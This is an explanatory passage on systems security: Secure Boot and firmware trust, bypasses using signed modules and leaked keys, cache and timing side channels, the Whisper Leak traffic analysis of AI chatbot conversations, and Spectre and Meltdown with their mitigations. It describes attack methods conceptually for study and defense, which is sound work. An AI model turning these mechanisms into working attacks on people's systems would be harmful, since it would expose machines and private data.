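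The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, outside Firecracker. Cimpanu (2026) explained in *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM* that a guest could change a packet after the kernel had checked it. Firecracker's short list of permitted system calls could not prevent this, because a virtual machine with a network connection has to be able to send packets.

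## Can firmware guarantee that a machine starts with trusted software?

A hypervisor can protect a machine only if the machine loads it unaltered, before anything hostile can run. According to Microsoft's *Force firmware code to be measured and attested by Secure Launch* (2020), memory integrity and Credential Guard, for example, work properly only if the firmware and hardware beneath them are trustworthy. Firmware can check whether a recognized company signed each program that runs during startup, but not whether the program is safe. Many machines have continued to accept signed programs years after their flaws became public.

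### From power-on to the kernel

A PC's processor begins by running code from a flash memory chip on the main circuit board. On most current PCs and servers, this firmware follows an industry standard called UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface). The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), divides the startup into six phases:

1. The first code initializes basic hardware.
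2. Early firmware sets up the mechanism that will check later programs.
3. Drivers start the storage, graphics and network hardware.
4. The firmware chooses a disk to start from.
5. A boot loader, a small program on that disk, finds the operating system and loads it.
6. The kernel starts.

Malware that runs before the kernel, known as a bootkit, can alter the kernel as it loads and disable security products before they start. It may also survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

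Firmware is far too large to meet Anderson's third condition, that people can analyze and test the mechanism completely. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) counted about 7.1 million lines of C in a laptop's firmware and 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel. Both counts come from machine code converted back into approximate source code, so they can be compared with each other but not with line counts of the original source code.

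In a 2025 talk, Matrosov and Pagani of Binarly, a company that sells firmware-scanning software, reported that only 10% of the firmware they analyzed correctly prevented code from running in memory that holds data, a basic protection in modern operating systems. They also reported that 98% of the firmware released in 2025 contained at least one high-severity flaw, though the average number per image was falling.

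### Secure Boot checks each program

With Secure Boot, each stage of startup checks the next stage's digital signature before running it. A company computes a hash of its program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact program.

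The firmware stores an allow list and a deny list, which is also called the revocation list. Both contain certificates and the hashes of individual programs. The rule is:

run the program only if it matches the allow list **and** does not match the deny list.

The firmware blocks an unknown program, and an entry on the deny list overrides one on the allow list. The NSA notes that firmware in a fast startup mode may skip the check for familiar or unchanged components.

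Two more kinds of key control who can change the allow and deny lists. The Platform Key usually belongs to the computer's manufacturer and authorizes changes to the Key Exchange Keys. Holders of Key Exchange Keys, including Microsoft, can sign changes to the lists.

Most manufacturers put Microsoft's certificates on the allow list, so Microsoft effectively decides what most PCs can run at startup. Every Linux distribution (version of Linux) builds its own boot loader and would have needed a new signature from Microsoft for each update. Distributions avoid this by using a shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft signs and that contains the distribution's own certificate. The firmware checks the shim, the shim checks the main boot loader, and the main boot loader checks the kernel.

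### Measured boot records each program

Measured boot keeps a record of what ran and blocks nothing. Before each stage runs, the previous stage sends its hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. The TPM combines the hash with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(program)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Software can add to these registers but can't set them to a value of its choice, and they return to their starting values only when the machine restarts. A malicious boot loader can't erase its own entry, because the firmware recorded it before running it.

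If someone replaces the boot loader with an unsigned one, Secure Boot blocks it from running. On a machine with only measured boot, the new boot loader runs, but the TPM register holds a different value. If the owner has tied the disk's encryption key to that register, the TPM will not release the key and the disk stays locked. The TPM can also report its registers to another computer, which is a form of attestation.

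The two mechanisms are easy to confuse. Microsoft's 2020 post attributed the measurements to Secure Boot. The NSA warns administrators that a machine can have a TPM and an encrypted disk while Secure Boot is off.

Both mechanisms depend on the first code to run. Malicious firmware could skip Secure Boot's checks or send the TPM the hash of the genuine firmware instead of its own. Something must therefore check the firmware, and on many Intel machines Boot Guard does this, serving as the root of trust for the startup. Code signed by Intel runs before the firmware and verifies it, according to slides from RSAC (2025), a security conference. This check ultimately relies on a hash that the manufacturer has permanently fused into the hardware.

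Microsoft's Secure Launch instead lets the early firmware run, then forces the processor onto a known, measured path before Windows starts. This should make flaws in the early firmware matter less, but some firmware keeps running after startup.

### Firmware that keeps running

On Intel and AMD processors, a special interrupt can pause the operating system and switch the processor to system management mode. The processor then runs firmware code from memory that the kernel and hypervisor should not be able to read or change. When the code finishes, the operating system resumes where it stopped. Manufacturers use this mode for tasks such as managing power and controlling writes to the firmware chip.

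The kernel can request services from this code and pass it data, so the code faces the same danger as a hypervisor serving a malicious guest. Matrosov and Pagani list several kinds of flaw in which the code uses an address supplied from outside without checking it. They rate the more serious kinds 8.2 out of 10 for severity. An attacker who already controls the kernel could use such a flaw to move into a layer that the kernel's security tools cannot inspect.

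Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to monitor, restart and update the machine remotely. It runs its own firmware and can keep working when the main processor is off. Because it can also replace the main processor's firmware, it has to check updates just as carefully.

Supermicro, a server manufacturer, issued three rounds of fixes for this check in about a year. Its controllers relied on a table inside each update to find the parts to verify, and an attacker could supply a misleading table. Supermicro released the first fix in January 2025. Matrosov and Pagani's team bypassed it, Supermicro fixed that in September, and the team bypassed the new fix in October. Supermicro released the third round in January 2026.

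### Why a signed program can be unsafe

A signature identifies the signer and shows that nobody has changed the program since signing. Microsoft tests other companies' programs before signing them, but tests can miss flaws, and a signature remains valid even if researchers discover new ones years later.

In *Signed and Dangerous*, Pagani and Vasilenko (2025) estimated how many signed startup programs, or modules, each machine accepts. They compared the allow and deny lists in about 4,000 firmware images, released by major manufacturers over four years, with Binarly's database of signed modules. A typical image accepted about 1,500 modules, and some accepted more than 4,000. The real numbers are probably higher because the counts cover only modules in that database.

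A serious flaw in any one accepted module can be enough to defeat Secure Boot. As an illustration, if each of 1,500 modules independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a flaw, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999^1,500, or about 78%. The flawed module doesn't have to be on the victim's machine already, because an attacker can bring a copy, though they generally need administrator rights or physical access first. This gives them a position beneath the kernel, much like the one King and colleagues' rootkits occupied.

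One module that Binarly found this way was a tool for updating the firmware on computers made by DT Research. It used a stored setting without checking it, a flaw (CVE-2025-3052) that could let an attacker corrupt memory and run unsigned code. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported DT Research's reply in *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025). The company said it meant the tool only for its own computers, where the firmware locked the setting. But Microsoft had signed the tool, and the signature was also valid on other manufacturers' machines. In June 2025, Microsoft added 14 hashes to the revocation list to cover several versions of this tool and a related one.

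Some signed programs are dangerous because of features their designers intended. The UEFI shell is a command-line tool that technicians use to diagnose a machine before the operating system starts, and some of its commands can change memory directly. Pagani and Vasilenko found 30 shells that hundreds of device models would accept.

CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (June 2026) listed 12 programs signed by computer and component makers, including Acer, ASUS and Toshiba. Eleven were shells and one was a boot loader. Each threatened only machines with that maker's certificate on the allow list, so fewer machines were at risk than with a program signed by Microsoft. The planned remedy was again revocation. AMD declined to issue a vulnerability number for its shell because it no longer provided security support for the product.

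CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (September 2026) describes a problem for which revocation would not have been the main remedy. Many manufacturers include a shell in the firmware itself for servicing, and the firmware is supposed to make it unavailable when Secure Boot is on. Stas Lyakhov of the security company Eclypsium found that an attacker who could change the startup settings could get around this restriction. The computer maker Gigabyte attributed the problem to a logic error in code from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to many manufacturers.

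CERT/CC mainly advised installing new firmware, which often requires the manufacturer's own tools. Four companies confirmed that the problem affected them. Insyde, another firmware supplier, believed most of its customers were safe because they had not put a shell in the part of the firmware that can run without a signature. The notice listed the status of 16 other companies, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, as unknown.

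### Eleven forgotten boot loaders

In July 2026, ESET (2026) described 11 old Microsoft-signed shims that most UEFI machines still accepted. They came from Linux distributions, diagnostic software and other tools, including a system that Finland's Matriculation Examination Board uses for school exams. An attacker could use any of them on a machine that had never run the original product. Martin Smolár, the ESET researcher who discovered them, said that "no new vulnerability is needed to bypass UEFI Secure Boot".

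The shims had flaws of their own, one of which the shim project had fixed about ten years earlier. CERT/CC explained that some companies had made their own versions of the shim and never updated them, and that nobody had revoked the old copies. The shims also accepted other old programs. Each shim contained its vendor's certificate, so it accepted boot programs that the vendor had signed. A vendor might have signed from a few to almost a hundred of these, many of them before well-known flaws were discovered.

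ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on June 9. More are probably in circulation, but according to ESET, no one can reliably say how many. Volunteers have publicly reviewed new shims before Microsoft signs them since 2017, but there is no complete record of the earlier ones.

### The limits of revocation

Firmware usually has about 32 kilobytes for the revocation list. In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in the boot loader that most Linux distributions use. The response added 3 certificates and 150 hashes to the list, which took up 10 kilobytes, nearly a third of the space. Microsoft had issued a fix for the Windows boot loader flaw that the BlackLotus bootkit exploited, but NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* warned in 2023 that Secure Boot still accepted unpatched versions of the boot loader. There were too many of these to fit in the revocation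 list on many machines.

Microsoft and its partners responded by revoking boot programs by version. Under the scheme for Linux, each boot program carries a generation number that increases with every security fix. The machine stores a minimum number for each type of program and runs only programs that meet it. Raising one minimum can therefore block every older build of that type.

On Linux, however, the shim enforces the minimum. A shim written before the scheme existed doesn't check the numbers, so an attacker can bypass the minimum by substituting an old shim. The firmware's own list still has to block these shims individually.

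Revocation can also stop a machine from starting if it still depends on a boot program that Microsoft has revoked. CERT/CC advises administrators to install the new boot programs and certificates before the new revocation list. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found that the copy of the list on the website of the UEFI Forum, which maintains the standard, lacked some hashes that were in Microsoft's copy. Manufacturers who used the Forum's copy left their machines open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

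### What changed when the certificates expired

The certificates that Microsoft issued for Secure Boot in 2011 expired in 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists their expiration dates and what each one is used for.

| Microsoft certificate from 2011 | Expired in 2026 | What it authorizes |
|---|---|---|
| Key Exchange Key | June 24 | Changes to the allow and deny lists |
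| UEFI certificate | June 27 | Other companies' boot programs and the firmware on add-in cards |
| Windows production certificate | October 19 | The Windows boot loader |

Old signed programs remained a problem after the UEFI certificate expired on June 27, because Secure Boot ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature. ESET explained that firmware continues to accept a program signed with the 2011 certificate unless someone revokes the program or the certificate, or removes the certificate from the allow list. Ignoring the expiry date also kept older machines working, since many of them start with programs that have only the old signature.

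Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) states that a machine without the 2023 replacement certificates still starts normally and receives ordinary Windows updates. However, it can no longer receive new revocations or fixes for the Windows boot loader. It will keep accepting old signed programs, even if researchers later find flaws in them.

Most supported Windows machines receive the new certificates automatically, and almost all those sold in 2025 already had them, according to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026). Some need a firmware update first. Machines running Windows 10 without extended support do not receive them. The new certificates are separate for boot loaders and for the firmware on add-in cards, so an owner can accept a graphics card's firmware without accepting every third-party boot loader.

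### Test keys in finished products

All these checks also depend on the private keys staying secret. In July 2024, Binarly's *PKfail* disclosed that manufacturers had shipped computers with a Platform Key that was meant only for testing. An attacker who holds the private half of that key can authorize changes to everything below it, including the allow list, and so would not need a flawed program.

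AMI had created the test keys, labeled their certificates "DO NOT TRUST", and included them in the sample code it gave manufacturers. It expected manufacturers to replace the keys, but some didn't. Binarly found 22 such keys in more than 10% of the firmware images it scanned, affecting almost 850 devices. The affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024. The same key could appear in gaming laptops and servers from competing companies.

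The private half of one key had been in a public code repository for at least four months, in a file protected by a four-character password. A public vulnerability record had already described the problem in 2016. The number of affected firmware images fell from 2017 to 2020, then rose again.

The label did not keep the keys out of finished products. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) noted that nothing in the process automatically stopped a manufacturer from shipping a test key. The Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates, began searching for such labels in 2019, but according to Binarly its search missed keys stored in compressed form. AMI told CERT/CC that it supplied the keys for development only. Phoenix Technologies, a competitor, said that every independent firmware supplier had at some time had a customer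 fail to replace test keys. Publicity seems to have worked better the second time, since by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among those released that year.

Manufacturers can replace a Platform Key with an update, but they can't replace a leaked Boot Guard key. Boot Guard relies on a permanently fused hash, which prevents anyone, including the manufacturer, from substituting a different key. In 2022, a leak of firmware source code exposed five private Boot Guard keys. The next year, a ransomware group published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including four Boot Guard keys that affected 116 MSI devices. With the right key, an attacker who can rewrite the firmware chip can make altered firmware pass Boot Guard's check.

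## How do side channels leak what a boundary forbids?

A side channel can leak a secret even if the processor blocks every forbidden access, whereas a stolen signing key or a flaw in a hypervisor can give an attacker access that a boundary should deny. Any computation takes time, uses power and changes the hardware's state, and an outsider who can measure these effects may be able to work out the secret. Anderson's reference monitor would have no request to reject, because the outsider never asks for the victim's data.

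### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For example, a tax program has to read the customer's income but should not report it to the program's owner. Operating systems could already keep such a program out of the customer's other files. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing on the data it was allowed to read, and called this the confinement problem. He noted that a customer may never learn of a leak, whereas wrong answers leave evidence.

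A dishonest program could write the data to a file or send a message. Lampson also listed less obvious routes. The program could encode a few bits in the bill it sends the customer, since its owner gets a copy. It could signal by opening and closing a file it is only allowed to read, while its owner keeps checking whether the file is in use. It could also switch between heavy and light use of the machine, so that another program can detect the changes in speed.

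Lampson called routes like the last one, which nobody intended for communication, "covert channels". Other programs also affect the machine's speed, so the signal is noisy. But he pointed out that if the sender has any effect on the speed, however small, a suitable code can get a message through, though perhaps very slowly.

In a covert channel, the sender deliberately passes information to the receiver, while in a side channel the victim program leaks it unintentionally. The same hardware can often carry both, but the defenses differ. Programmers can rewrite a victim program to leak less, but that doesn't help against a program designed to leak.

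Lampson proposed that the operating system make a confined program's visible effects match a pattern the customer chose, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. This could take a lot of computing resources, so he suggested limiting the rate of leakage as a less demanding alternative. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

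### How a cache reveals what a program read

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to its cores. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner (2014) timed reads on an Intel desktop processor. A read took about 44 clock cycles if the data was in the nearest cache, and usually 270 to 290 if it had to come from main memory. Page tables can stop one program from reading another's private data, but the two programs still share a cache, so each can affect how long the other's reads take.

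Suppose a victim uses a secret number from 0 to 15 to choose one entry from a table. The table is public, and an observer can read it too. At first, none of the table is in the cache. The victim reads one entry, and the observer then times a read of each of the 16. Only one read is fast, so it must be of the entry the victim used. If all 16 were equally likely beforehand, the observer has gained log₂(16) = 4 bits, which is the whole secret.

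Caches store data in blocks called lines, which held 64 bytes on Yarom and Falkner's processor. The example assumes that each entry has its own line. If every line held two entries, the observer could identify only the pair, gaining log₂(8) = 3 bits. If the whole table fit in one line, the observer would learn nothing about which entry the victim chose.

Noise reduces the gain. Other programs use the cache as well, so suppose the observer identifies the right entry only half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random. Each observation is then worth

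4 − (1 + ½ log₂ 15) ≈ 1.05 bits.

The part in brackets is the remaining uncertainty, which is 1 bit for whether the observation is right, plus log₂ 15 bits in the half of cases where it is wrong.

Repeated observations can make up for noise. If the victim uses the same secret 20 times, the right entry should come up about 10 times and each wrong entry less than once on average. The observer can then be almost certain of all 4 bits. The Spectre attacks on speculative execution also use cache timing to get data out.

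### Timing a secret key

The time a whole operation takes can be enough to reveal a key, as Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996). In RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used cryptographic methods, a computer raises a known number to a secret power. The simple version goes through the secret power one bit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. Each multiplication also takes a slightly different time depending on the numbers being multiplied.

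Kocher's attacker knows the input numbers and how long the computer took on each. The attacker guesses the next bit of the secret, calculates how long the steps so far should have taken for each input, and subtracts the result from the measured times. A correct guess explains some of the variation between inputs, so the remaining times vary less. If the calculation has *w* steps and the attacker has guessed the first *b* correctly, the remaining variance is

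Var(*e*) + (*w* − *b*) Var(*t*),

where *t* is the time for one step and *e* is the measurement error. Each further correct step lowers this by Var(*t*), and a wrong one raises it by the same amount.

Kocher tested the idea on a 120 MHz Pentium PC. The full calculation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24 milliseconds. He predicted that 250 timings would favor a correct guess over a wrong one 84% of the time, and in 2,450 comparisons they did so 88.5% of the time. An attacker can recover from a wrong guess because no later guess will fit the timings. The attack fails if the computer uses a new secret each time.

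Random delays are a weak defense, because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack needs 1,000 timings when their standard deviation is 10 milliseconds. Random delays with a standard deviation of 1 second raise this to about (1,000 ms / 10 ms)² × 1,000 = 10 million timings. Most attackers could not collect that many, but Kocher considered the margin too small by the standards of cryptography. The delays would also average several seconds.

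He preferred a technique called blinding. The computer multiplies each input by a fresh random number before the secret calculation and corrects the result afterward. The attacker cannot predict how long each step should take without knowing which numbers the computer is working on.

### Sharing a server with a stranger

Cloud computing let attackers share a victim's hardware by renting space on it. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues tested in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009) whether a customer of Amazon's EC2 service could get a virtual machine onto the same server as a chosen target, and what the customer could learn from there.

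The team ran 30 trials with its own virtual machines as targets, starting 20 more soon after each target. In 12 trials, at least one of the 20 ran on the same hardware as the target. The team also tried a less selective method against 1,686 public web servers. Over 18 days it launched 1,785 virtual machines, which at some point shared hardware with 141 of the servers, or 8.4%.

Once the researchers were on the same server as a website, they could tell from cache timings how busy the site was. On a laboratory machine set up like Amazon's, they also detected keystrokes in another virtual machine. They missed 5% of the keystrokes and timed the rest to within about 13 milliseconds, which they judged precise enough for existing methods of guessing passwords from typing rhythm.

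Ristenpart and colleagues did not extract any cryptographic keys. EC2 moved virtual machines between processor cores, and other customers' work added noise. Two of their own virtual machines, working together, could send only about 0.2 bits per second through the cache, but even that covert channel could carry a 256-bit key in about 21 minutes. They concluded that only avoiding shared servers gave unconditional protection, and proposed letting customers pay for machines of their own.

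Yarom and Falkner obtained much finer detail five years later. To save memory, an operating system or hypervisor may keep one copy of identical pages for several programs or virtual machines. None of them can change the shared copy, but a spy program can use cache timing to detect when the victim runs a particular part of the shared code.

Yarom and Falkner attacked GnuPG, an encryption program that, like Kocher's example, performed an extra multiplication for each 1 in its key. By monitoring GnuPG as it produced a single signature, their spy program recovered an average of 98.7% of the key's bits when both programs ran on the same operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines. The errors fell in different places each time, so they concluded that two signatures were enough to recover the key.

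These results came from laboratory machines with nothing else running, and the spy had to run on the same physical processor as the victim. Yarom and Falkner expected worse results on a busy server. GnuPG's developers changed the program to do the multiplication for every bit and discard the result when the bit was 0. Yarom and Falkner advised public clouds to stop merging identical memory pages from different customers.

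### Constant-time programming

GnuPG's change was a step toward constant-time programming, the main software defense against these attacks. A constant-time program runs the same sequence of instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever its secrets are. It also avoids instructions whose duration depends on the data. Its running time may still vary, but should not depend on the secrets.

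In the 16-entry example, a constant-time victim would read the whole table for every lookup. It could multiply the entry it needs by 1 and the others by 0, then add the results. The observer would find all 16 entries in the cache and learn nothing about which one the victim needed. The victim now needs 16 reads instead of one, which may be acceptable in a short piece of cryptographic code. Yarom and Falkner considered the extra work unreasonable for most other software, although their attack can extract secrets from that software too.

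The method relies on the assumptions that the processor takes the same time to execute an instruction whatever the data, and that it does not turn secret data into memory addresses on its own. Hertzbleed contradicted the first assumption and GoFetch the second.

### Hertzbleed and power management

Modern processors adjust their clock speed to stay within limits on power and temperature. Their power use depends partly on the data, including how many bits are 1 and how many change from one step to the next. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) found in *Hertzbleed* that the data could therefore affect the clock speed under a sustained load. In one test, an Intel processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, and spent more time at the lower speed when the data contained more 1s. The program ran the same instructions each time, but with more 1s its clock cycles took slightly longer on average.

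The team used this effect against two constant-time versions of SIKE, then a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. They designed inputs that, depending on one bit of the key, turned much of the remaining calculation into operations on zeros. These operations used less power, so the processor ran faster and replied sooner. Using another computer on the same network to time the replies, they recovered the full key from Cloudflare's version in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89. Attackers had previously needed physical access or a software feature for measuring power to exploit differences in power use.

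Both companies added a check that rejects such inputs. The check slowed this part of SIKE by 5% in Cloudflare's version and 11% in Microsoft's. The researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, reported that Intel and AMD did not plan to change their microcode, and it describes the cause as a feature of the processors, not a bug. Turning off the highest clock speeds stopped the leak in the team's tests, but it made the machines much slower and may not work in every configuration.

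Other researchers later broke SIKE with unrelated mathematical methods, so it is no longer safe to use. In 2023 the Hertzbleed team extended its attack to other cryptographic systems and used it to read pixels from another website displayed inside a page in Google Chrome. The team judged the risk to ordinary users limited because most web pages were not vulnerable.

### GoFetch and prefetching

A prefetcher is a part of the processor that predicts which data a program will need next and loads it into the cache early. Older types look for patterns in the addresses a program uses. A newer type also examines the data itself, and if a value looks like a memory address, the prefetcher may load whatever is stored there.

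A constant-time program never uses a secret as an address, but this type of prefetcher can do so without any instruction from the program. If secret data looks like an address, the prefetcher can load from that address and leave a trace in the cache. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) exploited this on Apple processors. According to its website, the attack extracted keys from four constant-time implementations, including Go's version of RSA and two methods designed to resist quantum computers.

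The attacking program needed only the privileges of an ordinary Mac application, as the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Hardware Vulnerability in Apple’s M-Series Chips*. The prefetcher is part of the chip's physical design, so Apple could not patch the flaw directly. The journalist Dan Goodin, quoted in Tsai's *GoFetch*, explained that developers of cryptographic software would have to add defenses instead. In December 2024, the researchers reported that they could also make a similar prefetcher in Intel processors leak information.

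Kocher's attack and the one on GnuPG exploited choices in the victim's code that its developers could change. Hertzbleed and GoFetch worked against code that already followed the rules of constant-time programming. Anyone who relies on constant-time code therefore has the processor's power management and prefetchers in their trusted computing base, and chip makers can change both without changing the instructions that programmers use.

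### Topics of encrypted AI conversations

Side channels can also leak information from encrypted traffic. An AI chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone who can observe the network connection can see the size and timing of each packet. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* reported that these patterns could reveal a conversation's topic.

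McDonald and Bar Or, the Microsoft researchers who developed the attack, trained software to recognize chosen topics from packet sizes and timings alone. They tested it on 28 language models, with more than 21,000 queries each, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*. The software often scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations it found with how many of its alarms were correct.

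An observer looking for a rare topic also has to avoid false alarms. If there are 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 10 false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or reported high precision even at that ratio, so an observer might pick out the few people discussing a sensitive subject. The attack identifies topics the observer has prepared for, and does not recover the text.

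Microsoft said it had worked with several providers to reduce the risk. TechNadu's *LLM Side-Channel Attack ‘Whisper Leak’ Exposes Encrypted Communications* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and others had introduced fixes, but that some companies' models were still unprotected.

A provider can pad packets to hide their size, or send several pieces of text together. A paper on a related attack, which Schneier included in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, evaluated both defenses. Padding uses more network capacity, and grouping makes the reader wait longer for each piece of the answer.

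## How does speculative execution let programs read across boundaries?

Kocher's timing attack and the cache attacks that followed could reveal only data that the victim was using at the time. Speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions it will need and runs them early, exposes much more data. In January 2018, researchers announced that the work a processor discards after a wrong guess leaves traces in the cache, and that an attacker can influence what the processor reads during that work.

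### How a processor guesses

A program's next step often depends on a value in main memory, which can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that while the processor waits, it saves a checkpoint of its registers, guesses what the program will do, and carries on. If the guess was right, it keeps the results and has gained time. If the guess was wrong, it goes back to the checkpoint and has lost little compared with waiting.

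The branch predictor makes these guesses. A branch is an instruction that determines which instruction runs next. A conditional branch has two possible outcomes, and the predictor records which one occurred recently. An indirect branch jumps to an address looked up as the program runs, so it can have many destinations. The predictor keeps a table of recent destinations and also uses a compressed history of the preceding branches. Return instructions, which end a function and go back to the code that called it, have their own small predictor.

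Processor designers long considered wrong guesses harmless because the program never receives the results. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), a team at Google, described the mistake formally in *Spectre is here to stay*. Let σ be the state that the processor's manual describes, namely the contents of the registers and memory. Let μ be the full internal state, which also includes the caches and predictors. A function *R* gives the official state for each internal one, and many internal states share the same official state. After a wrong guess, the processor may move from μ₁ to μ₂ with

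*R*(μ₁) = *R*(μ₂) = σ, but μ₁ ≠ μ₂.

The processor behaves as its manual specifies, but the manual covers only the architectural state, such as the values in registers and memory. Two processors can match in that state and still differ in their microarchitectural state, such as what their caches hold. A program that can measure time may still be able to detect the difference, because some operations run faster in one state than in the other.

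### Spectre and the bounds check

Suppose a kernel function holds a list of 16 numbers and lets programs ask about any position in it. The function first checks that the position is in the list. It then reads the number there and uses it to choose an entry from a second table, which has 256 entries, each on its own cache line. Kocher and colleagues' standard example works like this:

1. The attacker asks about valid positions, so the predictor comes to expect that the check will pass.
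2. The attacker asks about a position far outside the list, where the kernel happens to keep a secret byte. The length of the list is not in the cache, so the result of the check is delayed.
3. The processor guesses that the position is valid. It reads the secret byte and loads the matching line of the second table into the cache.
4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards everything except the change to the cache.
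5. The attacker finds out which of the 256 lines is now in the cache by timing reads.

If line 84 loads quickly, the secret byte is 84. The attacker can repeat the steps to read bytes at other positions. On a laptop with an Intel processor, Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second with unoptimized code. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome process running it.

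The function in this example has no programming error. Its check is correct, and according to the manual, the function never reads outside the list. Constant-time programming doesn't solve the problem either, because it protects secrets that a program computes with. As Mcilroy and colleagues pointed out, Spectre also exposes data that is merely stored in memory.

Another form, Spectre v2, exploits the prediction of indirect branches. The attacker's program trains the predictor with jumps to a chosen address, and the processor then predicts that a branch in the victim will go to the same address. This worked between programs because they shared a predictor, and because the predictor stored only part of each branch's address to save space. The victim briefly runs a fragment of its own code that leaves a trace in the cache that depends on a secret, even if the program could never normally go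 from that branch to that fragment. Kocher and colleagues confirmed that Spectre affected processors from Intel and AMD, and Arm-based processors from Samsung and Qualcomm.

### Meltdown and the late permission check

In 2018, operating systems usually kept the kernel's memory in every program's page table, with a permission bit that barred the program from using it. This avoided switching tables at each system call. On Linux, the kernel's part of the table covered all of the machine's physical memory, including other programs' data.

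*Meltdown*, by Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, showed that Intel processors dating back to 2010 acted on the permission bit too late. When a program tried to read a forbidden byte, the processor fetched it and let the next instructions use it before raising the fault. By then the byte had determined which line went into the cache. The attack read between 3.2 and 503 kilobytes per second, depending on the machine, so reading a gigabyte would take about 33 minutes at the highest speed.

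Meltdown broke the processor's enforcement of page tables, letting the attacker's own program read data that the page table forbade it to read. Spectre got around checks written in software by misleading the victim into making a read that its code should have prevented. *Fallout* (2019) notes that Spectre leaks only data that the victim could legitimately access. Foreshadow, an attack related to Meltdown, read data from secure enclaves.

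Neither attack can alter the victim's data, because the processor throws away whatever it computed on the wrong path.

### The first repairs and what they cost

The fix for Meltdown gives each program two page tables. The one in use while the program runs leaves out almost all of the kernel's memory, so the program cannot fetch it. The processor switches to the full table when it enters the kernel. *KASLR is Dead* had earlier proposed this design to hide the kernel's location from attackers, and reported a slowdown of only 0.28%. Lipp and colleagues found that it also blocked Meltdown, an effect its designers had not intended.

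The slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Open Telekom Cloud measured system calls on one of its servers in 2018. On one version of Linux, a call took 90 nanoseconds without the repair and 230 with it. At 50,000 calls per second, the extra 140 nanoseconds per call take up 0.7% of the processor's time. Netflix engineer Brendan Gregg put the total slowdown at about 2% for that rate, according to The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018). His figure may be higher because changing tables also disturbs the processor's cache of address translations. Gregg expected Netflix's own systems to slow down by between 0.1% and 6%.

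Spectre v2 needed different repairs. One of these, the retpoline, replaces an indirect branch with a return instruction, so the processor uses its predictor for returns. The retpoline first directs that predictor to a harmless endless loop, where any speculation stays until the real address arrives. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) noted that software makers had to recompile their programs to add retpolines.

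Processor makers also added ways to flush the predictor, erasing its stored history, and to partition it so that a program's training does not affect the kernel's predictions. Early partitioning was slow because the kernel had to switch it on at every entry. In Open Telekom Cloud's tests, it raised the time for a system call from 90 to 790 nanoseconds. On newer versions of Linux, a call took 50 to 65 nanoseconds with retpolines and 45 without them. Later processors partition the predictor automatically after the operating system enables the feature once at startup.

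Browsers had a harder problem because they constantly run untrusted code. Mcilroy and colleagues tested several defenses in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, using Octane, a standard set of programs.

| Defense in V8 | Slowdown on Octane |
|---|---|
| A barrier to speculation at every branch | 2.8 times |
| A retpoline for every indirect branch | 1.52 times |
| Forcing list positions into range by arithmetic | 10% |
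| Disabling all reads that follow a wrongly guessed branch | 19% |

The arithmetic defense replaces a requested position *x* in a list of length *n* with

*x* × [*x* < *n*],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Even if the processor guesses wrongly about the check, it reads position 0 and not the secret. In a correct run the multiplication changes nothing, which makes it look like wasted work. One V8 engineer wrote an optimization that removed some of these defenses by accident.

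None of the defenses was complete. McIlroy and colleagues found no practical software fix for another variant, in which the processor predicts that a read does not depend on an earlier write and so uses an outdated value. Chrome therefore moved different websites into separate processes, each with its own page table.

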